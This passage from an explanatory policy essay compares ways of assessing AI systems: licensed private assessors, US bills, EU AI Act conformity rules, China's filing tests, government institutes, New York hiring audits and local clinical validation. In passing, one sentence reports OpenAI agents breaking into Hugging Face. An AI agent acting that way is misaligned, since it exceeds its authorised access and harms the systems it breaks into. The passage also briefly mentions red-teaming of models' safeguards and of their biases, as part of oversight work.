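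The threat of losing a licence also seems to work better against some harms than others. A health ministry could count wrongly queued patients within months, but a government that wants to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic would have nothing to count until it was too late, so a careless assessor might keep its licence for years. This suggests that the licensed market fits everyday harms best, although most of the American measures that state a focus apply it to catastrophic ones.

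### American laws and bills

No American state has yet passed a law that sets up the full market. The table's account of SB 813 follows the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Most of the rest of the table comes from Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the legislation as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who is assessed | Who designates the assessor | Mandatory? | Model or place of use? |
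|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Anyone who chooses to hire an IVO | Government Operations Agency | No | Model or system, mainly the model according to Kalkar and colleagues |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | The auditors, who must register | Nobody; the state keeps a registry | Registration by 2029, but no duty to have an audit | Not specified |
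| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | AI systems whose companies volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | No, a pilot | System |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Nobody, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year from 2028 | Model |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Nobody; a state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
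| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Not specified; each IVO chooses which risks to assess | State attorney general | No | Not specified |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce | Yes if passed, twice a year | Model |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier models | Mainly CAISI | Provides for audits twice a year | Model |

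Unlike Illinois, which requires audits but has no official list of auditors, California will have official lists without requiring audits. The early SB 813 would have had private bodies certify AI models. Under the final law, a state agency only decides which assessors have shown the necessary expertise, a move from what ISO/IEC calls certification towards what it calls accreditation. The agency must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. A designated IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The agency must also write suspension procedures that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. If the clinic's director learned that a Californian IVO had examined the model, she would have some reason to think the assessor competent, but she would still have to find out what it had concluded.

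Connecticut comes closest to Fathom's bargain. The state sets the risk standards, companies take part voluntarily, and a company can use an IVO's verification as supporting evidence in a civil case. Because the pilot covers systems, an IVO could in principle examine a finished triage assistant and not just the model inside it. The examination would still not cover how nurses in a particular clinic use the assistant.

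The federal discussion draft also offers legal protection, but to the assessors. Nobody could sue an IVO except for wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues see why auditors might need some protection, because they have far less money than developers and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. But they would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would not allow protections that together left neither the auditor nor the developer liable. The draft's immunity is broader, since it would seem to cover an assessor who was merely careless.

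People who favour outside assessment disagree about whether to make it compulsory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that companies assessed only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to get deeper changes made. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries more that companies will test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both spoke to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A developer with something to hide can also stay out of a voluntary scheme. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that careful companies would pay for audits while the public remained exposed to the careless ones.

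California may soon go further. On 18 September, nine days after he signed both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to carry them out faster. The criteria for IVOs are now due on 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also set up a group of experts to advise on stronger rules. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the questions put to them include whether to station IVOs inside the developers' laboratories and have them verify the safety documents that state law requires.

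Newsom released the group's recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts want the state to set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They also want it to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or competence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California should consider having officials assign assessors to companies, and that officials should be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system.

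Hadfield was one of the four experts. Like her 2023 proposal with Clark, the recommendations would license assessors and make assessment compulsory. But the state would assign the assessors instead of letting developers choose them, which would remove much of the competition between assessors. None of this is law yet. The legislature was due back on 7 December, when members could begin introducing bills.

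### The supply of assessors

A duty to hire an assessor only helps if there are enough good ones to hire. METR, one of the best-known, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, though this comparison probably exaggerates its growth because donors may pay commitments over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. When OpenAI wanted outsiders to help explain how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it brought in two METR employees and a contractor.

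Several organisations of METR's size could probably manage the work of compulsory audits between them. Suppose the FRONTIER AI Act passed and covered all twelve companies that had published safety policies when METR counted them, though it would probably cover fewer because it applies only to very large developers. Two audits a year for each company would make 24. At $1 million each, the lowest figure Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-2, they would cost $24 million a year, so METR's new money would last almost three years. If each audit occupied five people for four months, which is only a guess, the work would need 40 people full-time. That is most of METR's staff, who also have research to do.

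Deeper audits would strain assessors' resources much more. OpenAI's search through its own old logs cost enough per day to have used up METR's $71 million in less than five months. An assessor who wanted to search on that scale would need the developer's permission and the use of its computers.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is also small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and the contractors they already use. Many of these people know each other socially and think alike about which AI risks matter, so a second assessor might easily miss what the first one missed. A proper audit may also need experts in privacy, mental health and physical safety, whom a small organisation of AI researchers is unlikely to have.

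Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor bring in specialist firms and would train academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. Large firms are also entering the field. Anthropic has announced that it will bring in staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. The field may therefore have enough people before those people have enough experience. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if lawmakers demand more audits than the field can supply, auditors will cut corners. Illinois has given the field some time to grow by starting its annual audits in 2028.

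### Starting with the model

Even a much larger field of auditors could not examine every use of AI as thoroughly as an AAL-2 auditor would examine a developer. In a survey from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Brundage and colleagues want to begin with the few companies that train the most capable models, because an improvement there benefits the many products built on those models. If an audit led the Californian developer to correct a dangerous behaviour in its model, clinics using the model would be safer, even if they had never heard of the auditor.

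Most of the legislation has the same starting point but is narrower. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at ordinary failures too, such as false medical information, while the Illinois law and both federal texts address catastrophic risks. Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill that, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, sets a particularly high bar. The government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A triage assistant that regularly sent feverish infants to the slowest queue would not meet that threshold.

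Kalkar and colleagues fear that these early choices will shape the whole profession, because assessors will hire and train people, develop methods and negotiate access for their first clients. If those clients are all developers, the field may become very good at answering developers' questions but have little to offer a hospital deciding whether to use a product. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers have confused whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should help.

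The case for starting upstream is convincing for faults that stay with the model wherever it is used, such as a willingness to help with a cyberattack, but much weaker for faults that arise in the European firm's software or at the clinic. The shortage of assessors is a more practical reason to begin with a dozen companies, but it doesn't require ignoring everyone else. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve independent assessment for high-stakes uses. The same model might need it when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when someone uses it to draft emails. A triage assistant would presumably need it too.

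## The case for public authorities

If the triage assistant began sending feverish infants to the slowest queue, the developer could withdraw the model, and a private assessor could withdraw its certificate. But the assessor could not make the clinic stop using the assistant, and neither the developer nor the assessor has a contract with the infants' parents. A public authority can have legal power over everyone involved, including companies that do not want to be assessed.

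The argument for public authorities is that they have powers a private body lacks. A private assessor sees only what its client agrees to show, while an authority can order a company to produce evidence. An authority can also ban a product and take up complaints from people it harmed, and courts can review the authority's decisions. In a democracy, its officials answer to a government that voters can remove. This accountability matters because someone has to decide, for example, how many patients a medical AI assistant may wrongly tell to wait, and patients have a better claim to a say in that decision than the developer's customers do.

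Public authorities can act quickly because they have the power to forbid. After the second 737 MAX crash, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the FAA did so two days later, which Boeing's delegates could not have done. In AI, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check, a fuller privacy notice and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Italy had no leading AI developer, and its regulator did not need to know how the model worked to get these changes.

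Some tests also require secret information that only a state holds. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. A private assessor without access to classified information could not judge many of the models' answers.

None of this means that officials must run the tests. In the EU they mostly don't.

### Who assesses what in the EU

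Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, and Article 43 determines who must check such a system before it goes on sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties in July 2026.

| What is assessed | Who assesses it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
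| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever that law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Nobody certifies them, but the Commission may evaluate them | Commission's powers since 2 August 2026 |

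A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality management, design process and technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity. A notified body is an outside assessor, usually a private company. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a national authority verifies the body, then notifies the Commission and the other member states that the body may assess products. A public authority takes on the notified body's role only when police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system.

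For most of the listed uses, the EU relies on the developer's own assurance before a system is sold and on public authorities afterwards. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, investigate complaints and order a system off the market. This is a much weaker check than approval in advance, because officials may not examine a system until it has harmed someone.

If the European firm sold its triage assistant to a hospital in Lisbon, two of these routes might apply. Emergency patient triage is on the list of high-risk uses, so the firm could do its own assessment. But software that guides treatment often counts as a medical device too, and a notified body must assess most such devices. The Omnibus gives precedence to the medical device rules where the two overlap, so a notified body would probably examine the assistant. If the firm sold only to the clinic in Kenya, the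 Act would generally not require either assessment.

The Omnibus also lets older systems continue without a new assessment. If the firm lawfully sells one copy before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that bought the assistant in 2029 could therefore get a product that nobody had assessed under the high-risk rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

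The European Union blames the postponement partly on late technical standards and partly on member states' delays in setting up their authorities and assessment systems. Lawmakers evidently did not expect enough newly designated bodies in time, so as a stopgap, bodies already notified under the product laws may assess AI in those products if earlier checks covered certain requirements, such as independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

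*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) reports that some academics criticize the Act for entrusting assessments to private notified bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. The Omnibus changes this a little by making the AI Office, a part of the Commission, responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These are mainly biometric systems, because product-related AI is excluded. The Commission must still entrust the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly. However, the Commission gains the power to take the work away from a body that does it badly.

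### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer and, if those aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, to evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the independent scientists who advise it. For these evaluations, it can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry them out. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

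No private assessor has comparable powers. Its client can end the contract, whereas a developer that refuses the Commission risks being fined and losing access to the European market. The Commission can also hire outside experts to test a model and still make the decision itself.

For AI systems under the AI Office, the Omnibus also lets officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms, and bring in outside experts and auditors. A company that refuses to submit can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. But these inspection powers cover systems, not models as such, and apply only to premises in the Union, so an inspector could not use them to enter an office in California.

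They also leave the triage assistant with more than one supervisor. The Commission would oversee the Californian model. Because a different company built the assistant, a national authority would oversee it and the hospital in Lisbon. Someone who suspected a fault in how the model and the assistant work together would need both authorities to cooperate.

### Filing a chatbot in China

China requires companies to get approval before they offer the public in mainland China a generative AI service that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which describes most chatbots. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file each such service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services.

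The company first tests the service itself or hires someone to do it. It submits the results to the provincial internet regulator, which examines them and runs its own tests. The provincial regulator then passes the application to the national regulator for a decision. A company whose product calls a model that someone else has already filed can usually just register the product with the provincial regulator.

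A technical standard from February 2024, since replaced by a similar national one, lists 31 risks the company must test for, in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical information. The company must write at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks. It then puts at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to the system, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

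A chatbot could easily pass by refusing to answer anything difficult, so there are two further tests. The company needs at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. In a sample of at least 300 questions from each set, the service must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

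This is a working example of local approval based on local norms. Officials in the country of use decide which answers are acceptable, and the assistant must reach a pass mark on tests in the users' language. Kenya's health ministry could do the same by requiring tests on 2,000 case histories in Kiswahili, with a limit on how many the assistant may get wrong.

Critics object that the system tests political conformity. The first group of risks includes content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with large batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and the process took months.

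The objection is strong, and changing the questions would not fully answer it. A company that doesn't know why it failed can't easily contest the decision, and a user who wants franker answers about Chinese politics can't vote for a different regulator. The Chinese system therefore has the power to forbid without much of the accountability that is supposed to justify giving the state that power.

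It also provides limited evidence of how a system behaves where it is used. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so a hospital might not need to file a triage assistant used internally by its nurses. A test made of written questions also would not show what a tired nurse does with the answers.

### Government institutes and Dubai's framework

The UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI have more technical expertise than most regulators but much less power. The British institute, part of the government's technology department, tests advanced models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. It also tests the models' safeguards by attacking them. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long developed measurement methods for industry. It evaluates models mainly for risks to national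 security, under agreements with developers, and also tests foreign models that anyone can download.

Both institutes depend largely on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models. Their results are evaluations, not certificates. When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator, would not evaluate systems comprehensively and did not aim to designate any system as "safe". A company whose model the institute tested before release can truthfully say that experts looked for certain dangers, but not that the government approved the model.

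One good reason to separate evaluation from enforcement is that developers may show more to an institute that cannot punish them. Such an institute can also publish an uncertain result without having to defend a ban or an approval. But someone else then has to act on its findings. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

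A jurisdiction too small to build such an institute could accredit assessors instead, and Dubai introduced a framework for doing so in 2026. Accreditation takes fewer specialists because the assessors do the testing, but the state still needs enough specialists to recognise a poor assessor.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has combined public law with private audits for longer than almost anyone. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine each tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

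The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 per cent of male applicants and 40 per cent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. In American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. The New York law has no such threshold, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

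*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how many employers posted anything. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
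|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study does not show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Some may have emailed their notices after candidates applied, which the students would not have seen because they submitted no applications. Above all, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If two employers used the same software, only one might need an audit, depending on how they described their own procedures. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

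The researchers call this "null compliance", in which an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law. The city kept no central register of audits and relied on complaints. But a rejected applicant would seldom know that a tool had been involved, let alone how much weight the employer had given it.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers did post were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that level, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is hearsay from people who sell audits, but employers did have a motive to withhold low ratios. A low ratio on a public website could help someone sue them, and their lawyers might well judge a fine of up to $1,500 a day to be the smaller risk.

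Even a posted audit could leave out a lot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or what evidence to collect. An auditor who examined only the tool could find that it gave men and women similar scores and never learn that managers ignored the scores of women with young children.

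The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, gives the main results of the audit, which came out in December 2025. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

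These results are evidence against the idea that legal authority is enough. They are weaker evidence against public authorities in general, because New York gave its agency few of the powers that would justify relying on one. *Null Compliance* describes an agency without proactive powers to investigate or demand evidence, and the law set no pass mark. The city also had power over employers but not over software companies based elsewhere, and Kenya is in roughly the same position with the Californian developer. But better powers would not have fixed everything, because the agency missed most of what the comptroller's staff found even though it had the 32 audits and could consult colleagues with technical knowledge.

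The comptroller's review of the agency is more favorable to the case for public authorities, because it shows one public body checking another's work, publishing the results and getting most of its recommendations accepted. The agency agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview companies and see their tools demonstrated. These commitments came two and a half years after enforcement began.

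The EU has avoided part of New York's problem. A provider whose system appears on the high-risk list can also decide that the system poses no significant risk and is exempt. But it must document its reasons and enter the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask for the assessment. Officials can at least find the companies that claim the exemption, if they have registered. The Omnibus shortened the database entries but kept the duty to register.

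### Capacity, speed and politics

Governments struggle to hire AI specialists, which Brundage and colleagues give as an argument for private auditors. New York's agency has had this problem, but the British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including some from leading developers. That is over twice as many people as METR employs. A government that pays competitively and offers interesting work can evidently build a strong team, but it is much less clear that twenty or a hundred governments could do so at once. Most authorities that might oversee AI also have other work. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

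Public authorities have a mixed record on speed. The EU agreed its rules in 2024, but after a sixteen-month postponement the main duties for the listed high-risk uses will start only in December 2027. If a national authority suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaks the rules, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Yet Italy's regulator got changes to ChatGPT within weeks. Authorities seem to be slow at writing detailed technical requirements and much faster at applying a general law to a product already in use. That would favour giving officials emergency powers early and writing the standards later, although a company could reasonably complain that it didn't know in advance what the officials would object to.

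The hardest objection to answer is that public authorities can be swayed by politics. China is the clearest example, but not the only one. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it tested how easily attackers could hijack them and how often they repeated what it called narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The second test may be useful to an American agency choosing a model, but it hardly seems politically neutral. Political pressure can also stop an authority from acting. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that European enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile and that Washington will not accept foreign limits on American AI.

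Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit the abuse of such powers. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, can cancel or reduce fines that the AI Office imposes on companies. Neither safeguard helps much when an authority is afraid to use its powers. An independent private assessor might be braver in its findings, but it would still need someone with legal power to act on them.

Leicht concludes that countries without a leading developer should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. This has practical advantages for Kenya. A health regulator that already licenses clinics could forbid them to use a triage assistant until someone had tested it with Kenyan nurses and patients. The regulator would not need to enter an office in California, and the European firm would have to supply the evidence or lose its Kenyan customers. But the firm might prefer to lose them if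 the market were small, and the regulator would still have to find someone who could run the test.

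## The case for assessors where the system is used

If Kenya's health regulator required a test of the triage assistant with Kenyan nurses and patients, the obvious people to run it would already be in Kenya. They would speak the language and have access to patients. They would also know the right answers, which a better-equipped laboratory elsewhere might not.

Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old who has had a fever since yesterday. At a hospital with a children's doctor on duty all night, the assistant could reasonably propose the "see today" queue. At a clinic that closes at five and is two hours by road from the nearest hospital, the same child may need to go first, because nobody will be there if she gets worse at six. An engineer in California can't judge the assistant's proposal without knowing the clinic's hours and its distance from the hospital. The clinic can also find out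 what isn't in the developer's logs, such as whether the nurse overruled the assistant and whether the child came back sicker.

Kalkar and colleagues turn this into a general argument about who independent assessment is for. They worry about a field built around developers' questions, partly because of who the first clients are, but also because developers influence what assessors get to see, which methods they use and what counts as good evidence. Placing evaluators in developers' offices may reinforce this influence. An assessor could therefore take no money from a developer and still work largely on the developer's terms.

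They also want assessors to serve two other groups. Organisations that deploy AI need to know how it will affect their work, staff and customers, and the public needs to know how it is affecting the services they depend on. Assessors would therefore look at accessibility, at who gains and who takes on new burdens, and at whether anyone really oversees the system. One of the authors, Gabriella Waters, wants people with disabilities to help test a system by attacking it, and wants trials in the homes and workplaces where people will use it. The authors work for organisations that promote or carry out this kind of evaluation, so they would benefit if lawmakers agreed. But they are right that the main American measures concentrate on models and catastrophes.

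A local assessor could be the organisation that uses the system, a national or regional institute, or the people the system affects. Each knows different things and may have its own reasons to bias the assessment.

### From a worry to a test

People at a clinic tend to have worries about a new system. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to turn such worries into things an evaluator can measure, before anyone chooses a test.

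The team first finds out who decides about the system, who will use it and whom it affects, and gathers the relevant policies, logs and rules. It then asks these people what matters to them, through interviews, workshops or surveys. A language model can summarise the written policies, but time pressure and unofficial workarounds usually come out only in conversation. Next the team sorts the concerns into "constructs", which are properties, behaviours or outcomes defined clearly enough that different people would look for the same thing. For each construct, it describes how the system might cause the outcome and what an observer would see if it did. The team records all this in a Context Brief, along with what remains uncertain, which questions a computer test could answer and which require watching people at work.

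One example is a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank applicants for the job of controlling train operations. Staff can also ask a chatbot about each applicant. One concern is that employees will rely on the tool too much and lose their own skills, so "over-reliance" becomes a construct. The suspected cause is that busy recruiters trust whoever is at the top of the list. An evaluator would want to know how often recruiters overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. The evaluator could not learn any of this by testing the ranking software alone.

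For the Kenyan clinic, the same steps might lead to tests like these, which are invented.

| Concern | Construct | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The nurses will stop thinking for themselves | Over-reliance | Actors play patients, the assistant proposes some wrong queues on purpose, and an observer counts how many the nurses correct |
| It won't understand how grandmothers describe a fit | Recognition of local descriptions | Nurses collect 200 such descriptions, and a computer test counts how many the assistant treats as a danger sign |
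| It will slow down the morning rush | Productivity | Staff time each patient from arrival to queue, on days with and without the assistant |
| If a child dies, they'll blame the nurse | Accountability | An evaluator checks whether the records show what the assistant proposed and who changed it |

The rail company is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real organisations to future work. They also acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills to run the process, and that the documents it relies on are often incomplete or out of date.

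Another weakness is that whoever commissions the work can influence which concerns the brief covers. In the rail example, senior managers commission it. They would probably be glad to measure productivity, but they may be less keen to find out whether the tool shifts blame onto frontline staff, which is also on the list of concerns. An employer that has already bought the software has another reason to keep the list short. This is a good reason for someone other than the employer to choose which staff and applicants the team talks to.

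### How hospitals test what they buy

Hospitals have a good deal of experience testing bought-in AI on their own patients, which they call local validation. A careful hospital does it in stages. It first runs the tool on the records of past patients, because it already knows which of them turned out to be seriously ill. It then runs the tool on current patients without showing staff the predictions. This can reveal problems with the live data, such as a laboratory result that arrives too late to be useful, without exposing anyone to bad advice. A few wards then use the tool in patient care, and the hospital compares them with wards that don't. It keeps checking afterwards, since patients, staff habits and software all change.

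In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-backed group, published voluntary guidance for hospitals. It advises them to ask sellers how they tested a tool, to check whether the tests covered patients like their own, and to monitor the tool in use. Since 2024 the American College of Radiology has also run a scheme to recognise imaging departments that keep a list of their AI tools, test each one before use and monitor it. The College vouches for the department's way of testing and leaves the department to judge the tool. In ISO/IEC terms the scheme resembles accreditation more than product certification, and a health ministry could copy it without hiring many AI specialists.

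Many hospitals do some local testing, but far from all of them do. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in January 2025 that 65 per cent of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61 per cent had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44 per cent had checked them for bias. A federal analysis of the following year's survey gave higher figures, about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. All these figures are self-reported, and they do not show how thorough the checks were. Most of the tools were predictive models that estimate a patient's risk, and those estimates are easier to score than a chatbot's advice.

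Expertise is scarce where local testing may matter most. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high profit margins, belonged to larger groups or built their own models. A poor rural hospital is less likely to test locally, though its patients may well differ more from the patients the developer tested the tool on.

A single clinic also sees too few of the patients who matter most. The target is that no more than one in a thousand patients with danger signs are put in the slowest queue. If a trial of *n* such patients finds no mistakes, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so meeting the target takes a trial of about 3,000. A clinic that sees three such patients a day would need 1,000 days without a mistake. Twenty such clinics could manage it in 50 days, but only if the assistant behaves the same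 way in all of them, and doubt about that was the reason for testing locally.

Several clinics can test together, though, and some in Kenya already have. In July 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits at 15 of them. Some clinicians had AI Consult, an assistant that read their notes in the background and showed a red warning for anything it rated unsafe. Doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Testing the model in San Francisco could not have shown that clinicians at first left many of the red warnings unresolved, or that they did better after Penda had colleagues coach them and tracked how they responded.

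The study is weaker as a basis for a certificate. Penda had built the tool and OpenAI had supplied the model, so both had a stake in the result. Patients treated with and without the tool also reported similar recoveries, with no statistically significant difference. A teaching hospital that had not invested in the tool could have repeated the study with more credibility.

### What patients and speakers can judge

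Patients can judge some things that their own clinic may miss, such as whether they understand the advice, can afford to follow it and would dare to ask the question. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a test of how AI systems answer health questions in India, in which ordinary chatbot users wrote the questions and rated the answers. The researchers, from Microsoft and two non-profit groups, first interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what a useful reply looks like. Paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

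One worker asked what to do when the older women at home say a newborn should breastfeed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The World Health Organization recommends breastfeeding within the first hour, so a chatbot that automatically sided with the doctors would usually be wrong. A test-writer in a distant laboratory might easily have written a case in which the older women were wrong instead.

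Native speakers rated the answers of three models for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. The researchers also had two AI models rate them, since developers often use AI judges to save time and money. The AI judges gave almost every answer close to full marks, while the native speakers used much more of the scale. The AI judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the native speakers' scores and about 0.40 with each other, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When picking the better of two answers, the native speakers favoured the Chinese model Qwen3 overall, while one of the AI judges, GPT-4o, favoured the Indian model Sarvam-M. A health organisation that relied on GPT-4o might therefore have chosen a different chatbot from the one its users preferred.

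This doesn't prove that the people were right. If a judge gives nearly everything full marks, its scores hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with anyone else's. The workers may also have been inconsistent. They rated accuracy by general impression, so they could have missed a wrong dose in an answer that sounded trustworthy. The researchers had deliberately written no model answers, partly because many of the questions had no single correct one.

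AfriMed-QA, a test that an international team published in 2024, raises the same difficulty. It contains about 15,000 medical questions in English, drawn from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. Lay readers consistently preferred the models' answers to clinicians' answers. They may have had good reasons, but few could have spotted a subtle clinical error. A local test of the triage assistant would need Kenyan clinicians to judge whether it chose the right queue, and patients to judge whether it understood them.

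Local people seem better at recognising when a system misrepresents them. Hamna and colleagues cite research by Hall and others in which raters from outside a region were more likely to accept stereotyped depictions of it as representative. In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator and the evaluation company Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, with over 300 more people online, to provoke biased answers from four models. The participants worked in English and in their own languages, and could recognise stereotypes, such as those about a neighbouring province, that a tester from elsewhere might not have recognised. Filipino speakers also helped write the 150 questions in Kalahi, a 2024 test about everyday life and values in the Philippines. The best model answered 46 per cent correctly and native speakers 89 per cent. Models have improved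 a great deal since, so the model's score is out of date, but testers can give new models the same questions.

### National institutes and the New Delhi commitments

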